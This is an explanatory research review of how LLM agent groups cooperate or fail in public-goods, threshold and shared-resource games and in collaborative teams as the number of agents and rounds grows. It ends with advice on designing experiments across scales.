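To study hundreds of agents with few model queries, Willis and colleagues queried a model once for each strategy instead of once for each move. They gave the model the rules, with the number of players as a variable, and asked for either a "Collective" strategy, prompted with words such as altruistic or prosocial, or a "Selfish" one, prompted with words such as opportunistic or self-interested. The model described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program.

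The researchers collected programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. After each round, each program received the number of other programs that had cooperated, but not their identities. The programs could not communicate with each other.

This design tests whether a general rule carries over to larger groups, but not how a model would reason from round to round among 255 others. All three models are also among their developers' smaller ones, and the researchers ran them with low reasoning effort to save money.

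Anyone can read a program to see how it handles group size. The paper prints the most typical program for each model and attitude in the public goods game. Claude's Selfish program may cooperate once two others have done so, whatever the size of the group. Two is two-thirds of the opponents in a group of four but about 3% in a group of 64. The program partly corrects for this, because its probability of cooperating then depends on the share of the group that cooperated. GPT's Collective program sets its threshold as a share, cooperating if at least half the group did so in the previous round.

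### Which groups did well?

Willis and colleagues scored each group from 0%, the lowest total payoff the rules allow, to 100%, the highest. For each model, they varied the mixture of Collective and Selfish programs, with 200 random draws per mixture.

In the public goods game, results differed mainly between models. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was Selfish. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%, and GPT's mostly Selfish groups came close to the worst possible result.

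Group size mattered more in the threshold game. When most programs were Selfish, welfare fell faster in larger groups for all three models. Groups did best when about half their programs were Collective, since any contribution beyond the threshold is wasted.

This can happen even if agents behave the same way at every group size. Suppose each agent independently contributes 40% of the time. A group of four then reaches the threshold in 52% of rounds, but a group of 64 does so in only about 7%, because the share of its agents who contribute stays close to 40%. If each agent contributes 60% of the time, the same increase in group size raises the success rate from 82% to 96%. So adding agents can make success more or less likely, depending on how often each one contributes.

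In the shared-resource game, Gemini's Collective strategies are brittle as groups grow. Its groups of four did well with any mixture of attitudes, but at N = 64, even a group made up entirely of Collective programs reached only 50% of the possible welfare. Dilution does not explain this loss, because the instructions for these programs were to benefit the group. Scarcity does not explain it either, because the resource's capacity grew in proportion to the group. Always taking the sustainable share would score about 95% at every size, and Claude's and GPT's Collective groups did well at all four sizes.

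It is unclear why Gemini's Collective programs managed with four agents but failed with 64. They were less cooperative than the other models' programs in a test of all possible histories of a short four-player game, cooperating 33% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. That alone does not explain why group size mattered. Willis and colleagues note that strategies in this game depend mainly on the remaining stock. A program with a fixed stock level written into it could work badly when the full stock rises from 16 units to 256, but this is a conjecture that would need to be checked against the programs themselves.

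### What happens when users copy success?

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' programs play in randomly formed groups, and each user compares its payoff with that of one other user. The better the other user did, the more likely the first is to copy its model and attitude. Occasional random changes keep every option available. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game, for 2,000 generations each time, with groups of 4 and 64. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations.

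| Game | Welfare, N = 4 | Welfare, N = 64 | Collective users, N = 4 | Collective users, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In all three games, the larger groups ended with more Selfish users and much lower welfare. The 23% in the threshold game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. Universal defection scores above zero because the worst possible outcome is falling one contributor short of the threshold, which wastes every contribution made.

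Small groups did not strongly favour cooperation either. If payoffs had no influence, random changes would keep the Collective share at about 50%. With four agents, the share ended above that level only in the shared-resource game. In the other two games, small groups still drifted towards Selfish strategies, but less than larger groups did.

Dilution accounts for at least part of this drift. In randomly formed groups of N playing the public goods game, a program that always keeps its point earns on average 1 − 2/N more per round than one that always contributes. Defection would therefore also spread among simple scripted agents if they copied more successful strategies, and the pressure to defect is greater in larger groups.

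The researchers suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some contain only Collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user's three partners are all Collective one time in eight. With 63 partners, this practically never happens. However, cooperation does not seem to depend on these lucky draws. The Collective share in the four-agent public goods game stayed at 40% when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out luck.

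The number of Selfish users is also a poor measure of how well a group does. When the researchers made users respond more strongly to payoff differences, the share of Collective users in the four-agent resource game fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish programs, which manage the resource well in small groups. With 64 agents, the same change left welfare at 8%.

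Copying success can instead increase cooperation if the rules reward it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with the same net cost of 0.5 per contribution as the four-agent games above. Cooperation improved most when players could sign contracts to pay each other or let a mediator act for them. Under these rules, selection for higher payoffs increased cooperation further. But the games had only two or three players, so the results don't show whether these rules would work for 64.

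Communication may also help, particularly when a group must reach a threshold. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* studies a game in which agents have to invest before the group earns any return. Specific numerical promises raised cooperation substantially among agents running on two small models, while vague slogans helped only a little. When a promise includes a number, the other agents can work out whether their own contribution is needed.

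### From five fishers to a hundred

Most experiments with GovSim, the shared fish pool described earlier, have used groups of five agents. In the original 2024 experiments, Piatti and colleagues ran it for 12 rounds with 15 models. The agents managed a fishery, a pasture or a polluted river, all with the same underlying mathematics, and could talk after each harvest. GPT-4o, the best model, made the resource last through the final round in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the weaker models used it up in the first round or two.

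Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original. They then mixed DeepSeek-V3, which had passed, with GPT-4o-mini, which had failed, in groups of five. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in all three runs, those with two survived in one run, and those with three never survived. The number of agents running the failing model can therefore decide the outcome even when group size stays the same.

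The scenario also affects whether models cooperate. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a household where agents had to remove trash, nearly all the models lasted 12 rounds, including several that had emptied the fish pool almost immediately. Failure in the fishery is therefore not a stable measure of how cooperative a model is.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishing lake, write their own laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, the lake eventually yields 28 fish per round and each agent needs seven, so it can feed only four of the five. Agents often proposed exiling someone, but across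 all settings they passed only 1.6% of the exile laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled. Group size changes only when agents leave, so the study does not test whether larger groups cooperate less.

Yuan and colleagues did vary group size, from 5 to 100 agents, using one Qwen model throughout. With all six existing prompting methods they tested, survival declined as the group grew, and the pool had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. Their own method, which tells each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene they can all see, kept survival steady up to 20 agents in the fishery and the pasture. At 50 agents, the pool still lasted for more than half the episode.

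The failures had different causes. With some methods, agents ignored the group's size and took half the pool, while with others they predicted that everyone else would take a lot and tried to take it first. At 100 agents, four of the six existing methods led more than 20% of agents to ask for at least half the pool in the first round. Dilution cannot fully explain this collapse, since a different prompt made the same model much more restrained in the same game.

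Larger groups are especially fragile in GovSim because a single agent can take the entire resource. In the resource game of Willis and colleagues, an agent can take at most twice its share, so one defector among 64 barely affects the stock. Whether adding agents makes a shared resource more vulnerable therefore depends partly on how much of it one agent can take.

### What can twelve rounds of survival show?

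Twelve rounds are enough to reveal steady overfishing, because the pool's growth magnifies any shortfall. A group that takes 51 fish per round, one more than the sustainable catch, starts successive rounds with 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 fish, and empties the pool in the sixth.

The test is much weaker at detecting rare mistakes. Yuan and colleagues extended their episodes to 120 rounds with five agents. Under their own prompting method, the agents usually took almost exactly half the resource between them. Occasionally, though, they divided the whole pool, instead of half of it, by the number of agents, and that single error ended the episode. In the pollution scenario, half of the runs had collapsed by round 28. In the fishery, the pool stayed full until the final rounds, when using it up is the best policy.

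The perfect scores in the replication by Curvo and colleagues are also compatible with a considerable risk of collapse, because each comes from only three runs. A group with only a 37% chance of lasting 12 rounds would still do so in all three runs about 5% of the time.

A group can also survive without using the resource well. In that replication, GPT-4o agents survived every run, but they did so by underfishing, catching only 59% of the sustainable total. A pass-or-fail survival score does not measure this shortfall.

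Published survival percentages are not always comparable. Piatti and colleagues define the survival rate as the share of runs that last all 12 rounds. Yuan and colleagues report the average share of the 12 rounds that the pool survived, so a group that destroys it in the first round scores 8.3% instead of zero.

### Experiments with people

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from that of incentives by testing groups of 4 and 10 people at two returns to the giver, 0.30 and 0.75 per unit contributed. People contributed less when the return was lower, but at the same return, groups of 10 did not contribute less than groups of 4. The decline usually associated with larger groups came from dilution of the giver's return rather than from the number of people.

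Willis and colleagues doubled contributions at every group size, so givers got back less of each point they contributed as the group grew. Their design therefore did not separate the effect of group size from the effect of this dilution. Multiplying contributions by N/2 instead would return half of each point to the giver in any group. If LLM strategies still cooperated less at N = 64 under that rule, dilution could not be the reason.

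Large groups can also fail to cooperate when nobody gains by defecting from full cooperation. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had people choose how much effort to make. Effort was costly, and everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Each person did best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so full effort by everyone was stable. Large groups still fell to the lowest effort level available, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest.

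Doubt about whether others will cooperate is enough to produce this result. Suppose a player gives up one point to make a high effort and gets two back if everyone else does too. The effort is worthwhile only if there is a better than 50% chance that everyone else will make it. If each other player is independently 95% likely to do so, that chance is 95% in a pair but 46% in a group of 16. A careful player would therefore make the effort in the pair but not in the larger group, even if they were equally greedy in both.

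The tests by Yuan and colleagues in which every agent must pick the same target have a similar weakest-link structure. Success with the existing prompting methods fell as teams grew from two agents to five. But an agent that picks a target alone wastes only one step, and the hard part is guessing which target the others will pick, so these tests do not show whether LLM agents would hold back substantial effort because they doubt one another.

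Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, found that how a group reaches its size also matters. Groups that started large failed to sustain high effort, but some that started as pairs and grew slowly did sustain it at the same final size, provided that newcomers had seen how the group behaved before joining.

Piatti and colleagues ran a loosely related experiment. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three rounds before a fifth joined. The newcomer had not seen the earlier rounds, and its instructions were to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 in the ordinary five-agent game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one successful run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to reduce its harvest.

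The newcomer was both uninformed and greedy, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of growth. A closer counterpart to Weber's experiment would add ordinary agents one at a time and let only some of them read the group's history. The history may not help LLM agents as it helped people, since longer records often reduced cooperation in Liu and colleagues' games.

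## What overloads agents as a working team grows?

In a team that shares one goal, no agent gains by holding back. Adding agents can still hurt the team, because each new agent is one more to read, answer and wait for. This load depends largely on which agents talk to each other. The evidence for a general limit of three or four agents is weak.

### The arithmetic of talking to everyone

A team of N agents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 190 for twenty. If every agent messages every other agent in each round, each pair exchanges two messages, for a total of N(N − 1). Four agents then send 12 messages per round and sixteen send 240, so a team four times as large sends 20 times as many messages.

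A single agent's inbox grows more slowly, from 3 messages per round in a team of four to 15 in a team of sixteen. But an LLM has access only to the messages in its prompt, so agents often have to reread old ones. If each prompt includes every message received so far, an agent reads 570 messages over 20 rounds in the smaller team and 2,850 in the larger one, counting repeats. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples both figures.

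Requests can also pile up. Suppose an agent can handle ten messages per round and each teammate sends it one. It keeps up in teams of up to 11 agents, so tests with four or ten agents would reveal no problem. In a team of 16, it falls behind by five messages per round. After 20 rounds it has 100 unanswered messages, and a new request waits about ten rounds.

An agent's information also goes out of date faster as the team grows. If each teammate has a 5% chance of changing a shared file in any round, the file has an 86% chance of staying unchanged for a round in a team of four, but only a 46% chance in a team of sixteen.

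A fixed budget also puts pressure on a growing team. LLMs read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers pay for each one. The table is based on an assumed budget of 4,800 tokens, shared equally among the team, and an assumed 20 tokens to read each message. It leaves out the tokens used for writing.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Messages per round | Tokens per agent | Left after reading one round of messages |
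|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 600 | 460 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 480 | 300 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 300 | 0 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 240 | short by 140 |

This budget dilution occurs only when agents share a fixed allowance. In the simulated company, every agent had its own turn in each round, whatever the group size, so dilution is unlikely to have caused the losses at twenty agents. Longer prompts could still have caused them.

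The message counts are also upper limits, since few teams have every agent message every other agent. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which token use rose directly with the number of agents, and adding agents beyond a certain point made the results worse.

### Does reasoning become too thin beyond four agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, argue that under a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes "prohibitively thin beyond 3–4 agents". They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

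- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three other agents and checks their work.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

The experiment covered nine models and six benchmarks, including tests of financial analysis, software repair and planning in Minecraft. The researchers report that every set-up used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The last column of the table shows that average divided by the number of turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

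| Set-up | Success rate | Turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 667 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 421 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 184 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 173 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 108 |

If the budgets really were equal, hybrid teams had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as the single agent and still succeeded almost as often. That would be evidence against the claim that too little reasoning per turn is the main problem.

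But the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent achieved about five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid teams. With such similar success rates, the hybrid teams must have used almost five times as many tokens, unless the two figures include different kinds of tokens. The published step limits also differ. The single agent could take 10 steps, while three debating agents, each with three steps in each of three rounds, could take 27 in total.

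The averages also combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% for the single agent to 63.1% for centralised teams, whose members could research different parts of a question at the same time. In Minecraft planning, success fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on the kind of team. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. These teams were small, so the losses came from dividing the task unnecessarily and would be weak evidence about the effects of growing from four agents to sixteen.

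To predict larger teams, the researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns T used by *n* agents (T here does not mean episode length):

T = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have only about 30 tokens per turn, and the claimed limit rests on this kind of arithmetic. However, the formula is based on averages for set-ups with one to four agents, which differed in structure as well as size. It gives about 24 turns for three agents, whereas independent teams of that size used 11.4 and decentralised teams used 26.1. Much of the apparent effect of adding agents therefore comes from having them communicate.

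A smaller test by the same researchers with up to nine agents showed no common limit at three or four. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams showed diminishing returns beyond five.

### What the regression supports

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to success while holding the others constant. The table lists the terms most relevant to overload. An estimate of 0.040 means success rises by four percentage points when the factor increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A term with two factors estimates how the effect of one changes with the other.

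| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.040 | −0.074 to 0.155 |
| Overhead (extra turns compared with a single agent) | 0.011 | −0.033 to 0.056 |
| Messages per turn | −0.013 | −0.059 to 0.033 |
| Overhead × number of tools | −0.033 | −0.084 to 0.019 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | −0.236 | −0.396 to −0.076 |

The first four intervals include zero, so the data do not show whether these factors helped or hurt, and overload remains possible. The researchers measured overhead once for each set-up and reused that value across all the benchmarks. With only five values, a regression can hardly separate the effect of overhead from the effects of other differences between the set-ups.

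The last row suggests that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. The researchers put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. But this evidence also weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark, with the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) rising from 0.004 to 0.105.

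Single-agent success on its own remains a reliable predictor of team success, but its estimate is positive. It mainly reflects that tasks easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team.

The individual results give the 45% rule some support. On 20 software-repair tasks, GPT-5 nano solved 5% alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 30% to 55% in teams. With so few tasks, each percentage is uncertain by about 20 points. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle. The rule helps a developer decide whether to use a team, but not how large the team should be.

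Unequal compute budgets can also make teams look better than they are. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the apparent advantage of teams came largely from using more computing power, with some important exceptions. Comparisons between small and large teams have the same problem if each added agent gets its own compute budget.

### Limiting who talks to whom

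A team does not need a link between every pair of agents. The table compares four ways of connecting sixteen agents, assuming messages can travel in both directions.

| Structure | Links | Direct partners of the busiest agent | Steps between the most distant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 120 | 15 | 1 |
| One hub linked to all others | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Chain | 15 | 2 | 15 |
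| Tree with up to two branches per agent | 15 | 3 | 7 |

A hub removes most of the traffic but leaves one agent with as many partners as before. A chain or a tree spreads the load better, but information takes longer to cross the team.

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, an early attempt to grow teams this way. MacNet arranges agents in a network whose links point one way and never form a loop. An "actor" agent at each point in the network produces a draft. A "critic" agent on each link asks for improvements, and the next actor revises the draft. Later agents see only the finished draft, not the discussion that produced it.

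This rule reduces how much text accumulates. Suppose every pair of actors is linked, with three exchanges on each link. If every discussion is passed on, the last actor has to read about 305 pairs of instructions and drafts in a network of 10 actors, and 6,605 in a network of 50, by the researchers' formula. Passing on only finished drafts cuts these to 75 and 435. The reading load then grows in proportion to the number of actors instead of its square.

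The MacNet researchers report that performance followed a logistic curve as teams grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They also report effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. That total includes a critic for each link between actors, so a fully linked network of 45 actors has 990 critics and 1,035 agents in all. This makes MacNet's agent counts hard to compare with those of teams in which every agent does its own part of the work.

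Even the original MacNet results varied by task. With about four actors running on GPT-3.5, the six network shapes averaged between 56% and 65% across four benchmarks, compared with 58% for a single model that reasoned step by step. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the single model scored 61% and all six networks scored lower, between 37% and 55%.

Kim and colleagues later found that similar teams nearly doubled success in financial analysis but more than halved it in planning, so a single growth curve for all tasks looks unlikely. MacNet still shows that a team can grow without rapidly increasing the text each agent receives, provided that a finished draft contains what the next agent needs. Passing on only the finished draft would work less well when agents must respond to one another's changing plans.

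### Three agents against six

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad et al., 2026) varied team size in a task of that kind. Agents explored a simulated world, collected resources and made tools. More valuable resources required better tools and more agents acting together. Teams of three and six agents either worked without communicating, followed a leader, or discussed their plans one after another in a chain. The table gives the average score and number of steps completed over five runs, with standard deviations for the scores.

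| Structure and model | Score, N = 3 | Score, N = 6 | Steps, N = 3 | Steps, N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication, GPT-5.4 | 809.0 ± 405.8 | 691.4 ± 303.5 | 99.8 | 68.4 |
| No communication, GPT-5.4-mini | 146.8 ± 141.6 | 86.8 ± 34.5 | 117.4 | 82.2 |
| No communication, Llama-4-Scout | 30.4 ± 8.0 | 32.6 ± 8.0 | 62.6 | 53.2 |
| Leader, GPT-5.4 | 266.8 ± 174.1 | 230.4 ± 167.0 | 68.2 | 46.0 |
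| Leader, GPT-5.4-mini | 39.4 ± 24.3 | 141.8 ± 89.2 | 88.4 | 63.4 |
| Leader, Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 ± 6.6 | 50.8 ± 6.5 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Chain, GPT-5.4 | 181.6 ± 84.5 | 34.6 ± 14.8 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Chain, GPT-5.4-mini | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 61.8 | 22.6 |
| Chain, Llama-4-Scout | 18.4 ± 5.9 | 19.8 ± 11.9 | 29.4 | 14.2 |

Only two changes in score are clearly larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.4's chain lost about four-fifths of its score, and Llama-4-Scout's led team doubled its score. GPT-5.4-mini's led team probably also did better when it grew. The researchers attribute the 15% fall among GPT-5.4 agents that did not communicate to competition for resources, but the runs vary so much that the fall could easily be chance.

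Time explains much of the pattern. Each episode had a wall-clock time limit, and the simulated world advanced only when every agent had a plan, so larger teams were more likely to be waiting for a slow agent. Even among teams that never communicated, larger ones completed fewer steps.

The chain suffered most because each agent had to wait for the one before it. Its step count fell by more than half with all three models. For the two smaller models, the score per step roughly doubled, so the larger teams worked better at each step but had too few steps to benefit. If the episodes had limited steps instead of time, the same growth might have looked like a success. For GPT-5.4, the score per step also fell, perhaps because the episodes ended before the agents could reach the most valuable resources.

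Messages per run rose by 31% to 129% in the teams that communicated. Those runs also had fewer steps, so messages per step rose to between two and about four times their earlier level. Yang and colleagues did not run a reference policy at both team sizes, so their scores show which teams slowed down but not what share of the best achievable score they lost.

### Teams that write software

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book, which argued that adding people to a software project can reduce productivity. The agents had roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Across eight applications, teams of six to eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and the researchers conclude that this is the most efficient range.

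Tokens per agent is a misleading measure of efficiency, though, because the customer wants one application, however many agents build it. Suppose a project takes 64 units of work in total, plus one unit for each message in a single round where every agent writes to every other. The work per agent is then 64 units for one agent, 19 for four, 15 for eight and 19 for sixteen. Going from one agent to eight reduces the work per agent because more agents share the fixed 64 units, but it raises the total from 64 units to 120.

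In the real experiment, too, total token use rose with every increase in team size. The extra tokens could still be worthwhile if larger teams built better applications or finished sooner, but Wu and colleagues do not report quality or completion time by team size. The rise in token use also does not show whether members of larger teams cooperated less well.

The researchers also designed a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. On five applications, it completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system. It also used four times as many tokens and nearly six times as much time, so the structure may not account for all of the improvement. In a comparison with a single agent, Claude Code, the team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. The team used a similar number of tokens but took longer.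 These comparisons did not vary team size, so they cannot show that a coordinator prevents losses as a team grows.

Coding teams can struggle even when they have few messages to read. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together perform worse than one alone. Two agents have only one link between them, so a growing number of links cannot explain the drop. When a team of sixteen fails, it therefore makes sense to check first whether two of its agents can divide a job and combine their work.

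### Overload or unwillingness?

The test proposed earlier for the simulated company, sending agents fewer requests, can also separate overload from unwillingness in other teams. Suppose an agent receives 15 requests per round and answers three. It may be able to handle only three, or it may be willing to answer only a fifth of the requests it receives. If software shows the agent just three requests at a time and holds back the rest, an overloaded agent answers all three, while an unwilling one answers 0.6 on average. The test should measure the share of visible requests that the agent answers, because the number of answers per round may stay at three even if overload was the only problem.

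The shorter prompt should contain the same rules, goals and information about the other agents. Otherwise a change in behaviour could come from what the agent no longer sees, such as its rivals' earnings. An experimenter can also run the test in reverse, by giving a team of four the inboxes of a team of sixteen. If helping falls, load alone is enough to cause the problem. Replacing the extra requests with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the cause is the number of requests or the length of the prompt.

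To test for dilution, an experimenter could give each agent in a team of sixteen as many tokens and as much time per round as an agent in a team of four. The experimenter should measure how much agents help each other, because a larger budget can raise total output even if each agent spends all of it on its own tasks. If they do not help each other more, unwillingness becomes a more likely explanation, but the agents may also be following a poor procedure that more thinking does not correct.

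A hierarchy reduces the number of partners each worker has to track, but a leader may also order an unwilling agent to help. Better cooperation under a leader would therefore not prove that the agent had been overloaded. A scripted relay that sorts and forwards requests without giving orders would be a cleaner test of overload. A hierarchy can also fail because it adds work of its own. In the six-agent teams of Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 691.4 without communication and 230.4 with a leader, but the lower score is not evidence that its agents were unwilling to cooperate.

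Some overloaded agents may also be selective, helping others when they have time but putting their own tasks first when they do not. A shorter inbox would restore cooperation in that case too. To detect this priority, the experimenter can keep the load high and record which jobs the agent drops. An agent that is only overloaded should drop its own tasks about as often as other agents' requests, if both are equally easy and equally prominent in the prompt.

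## How should a test across agent counts and episode lengths be designed?

Researchers should decide in advance what loss would count as brittle, vary agent count and episode length together, and run a reference policy at every combination. For a model as variable as DeepSeek-R1, they also need about 25 runs per combination, compared with the five that Yadav and colleagues used. Simulations can extend the test to hundreds of agents, but only if their results match those from live agents in small groups.

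### State the strategy and the loss that matters

The strategy under test includes everything that shapes an agent's choices: the model version, the prompt, the memory the agent can read, and the temperature, which controls how random its replies are. These should stay the same at every scale, apart from facts that have to change, such as the number of agents.

The experimenter should then decide how large a loss would matter. For example, a strategy could count as brittle if its share of the ceiling falls by at least 10 percentage points between the smallest and largest settings. This rule only makes sense for groups that do reasonably well at the baseline. GPT-4.1-mini reached 6% of the ceiling in the simulated company, so its share could not fall by 10 points however badly it did in a larger group. The experimenter could therefore require a baseline share of, say, 40%.

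Writing down the main comparison in advance also reduces false alarms. A test with nine combinations of agent count and episode length allows eight comparisons with the baseline. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

The plan needs a date that others can verify, so it should be deposited with an outside archive before the first run. Itkin recorded predictions for his simulations but stored them in his own repository with the results, so, as he acknowledges, the repository's history cannot show which came first.

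### Cross agent count with episode length

Yadav and colleagues changed either the number of agents or the number of rounds, but never both. That design cannot reveal a problem that appears only when both are large. Suppose each agent receives one message per round from every teammate, and all of them stay in its prompt. The table shows how many messages the prompt contains by the last round.

| Agents | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
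|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 10 | 90 | 180 | 360 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 760 |

If agents can handle up to 400 messages, only the group of 20 playing 40 rounds fails. An experimenter who starts with five agents and ten rounds, then raises one number while keeping the other at its starting value, tests only the first row and the first column, where every group succeeds.

The values in this grid double at each step. Adding five agents probably matters much less in a group of 100 than in a group of 5, so equal steps would use many runs on settings that hardly differ. Willis and colleagues multiplied group size by four at each step, from 4 to 256, but kept every game at 20 rounds. The middle values are worth keeping because Flint and colleagues warn that some risks may arise only at intermediate sizes.

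Rounding can also create false effects of scale. A task in the simulated company takes two rounds, so an episode with an odd number of rounds leaves one unused. The simulation's 100 pieces of information divide evenly among 5, 10 or 20 agents, but not among 40. In the threshold game of Willis and colleagues, half the group must contribute, rounded up, which is 50% of a group of four but 60% of a group of five.

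### Decide what else may change

Adding agents also changes other features of the task. For each feature, the experimenter can either accept the change or adjust the task to keep that feature constant.

| Feature | Let it change | Hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the simulated company | 100 pieces in total, so 20 agents start with 5 each | 10 pieces per agent, so 20 agents share 200 |
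| Shared resource | The fish pool stays at 100 | The pool grows in proportion to the group |
| Incentive to contribute | Contributions always double, so each giver gets less back in a larger group | The multiplier rises with the group, so each giver gets the same amount back |
| Time needed | Every group has the same number of rounds | Groups that need more rounds to exchange information get them |
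| Reading load | Larger groups produce longer prompts | Smaller groups receive irrelevant text to match the length |
| Computing budget | The team shares one budget | Each agent has its own fixed allowance |

Whether to hold these features constant depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who plans to add ten agents to an existing system should let the features change in the test if they will change in practice. To find out whether the strategy itself still works with more partners, a researcher should hold as many of them constant as possible.

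A test cannot hold everything constant. With 20 agents, raising the number of pieces from 100 to 200 restores each agent's starting stock of ten but doubles the length of the directory. Either way, each agent starts with a twentieth of the pieces and so needs the same amount of help, but each piece is in twice as much demand when there are only 100.

Both versions are defensible, so the experimenter should run both. They are identical at ten agents, where each agent has ten of 100 pieces, so the second version needs new runs only at the other agent counts.

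### Run scripts and automated versions at every scale

The reference policy should run at every combination of agent count and episode length, because a formula for the ceiling can be wrong. In the simulated company, the formula puts the ceiling at 300 tasks for ten agents over 30 rounds, but the scripted reference policy completed 314. The script makes no model calls, so an experimenter can run it hundreds of times and measure the ceiling almost exactly.

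A second script that makes random choices can test the performance measure. Itkin used this check on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which LLM agents decide whether to work and how much to spend. Researchers had cited EconAgent for reproducing Okun's law, which links a country's output to its unemployment. But when Itkin made the agents work or stay home at random, the correlation between the two was even stronger, at −0.998 compared with the published −0.918. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so the correlation is not evidence of how they decide. If random agents also score lower as N or T grows, the measure may account for part of any drop in LLM agents' scores.

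Every run should also draw new tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, found that 64 test maps were too few to measure one agent's success rate to within five points, no matter how many times the researchers repeated the training. Repeating a single scenario has the same weakness, because it gives a precise answer only about that scenario.

Researchers should also run the automation test, in which software makes or answers the requests, at every scale. A group of ten may fail because its agents are unwilling to share, while a group of twenty may fail because its agents lose track of requests. The software should send each agent the same number of requests per turn at every group size, so that the effects of workload aren't mistaken for differences in willingness to share.

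These versions need at least as many runs as the ordinary one. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the steadiest of the better models in ordinary runs, with a margin of ± 2.9 tasks, but its margin rose to ± 25.4 when software answered the requests.

### Separate the announced end from the real one

Three sets of runs can separate the effects of more rounds, a later announced end and a longer visible history.

| Set | Announced rounds | Rounds played | Past rounds visible |
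|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 40 | All |

Comparing set A with the first 20 rounds of set B shows the effect of the announced end, since nothing else differs up to that point. Comparing the first and second halves of set B shows how behaviour changes over time when the visible history stays short. Comparing set B with set C shows the effect of a longer history.

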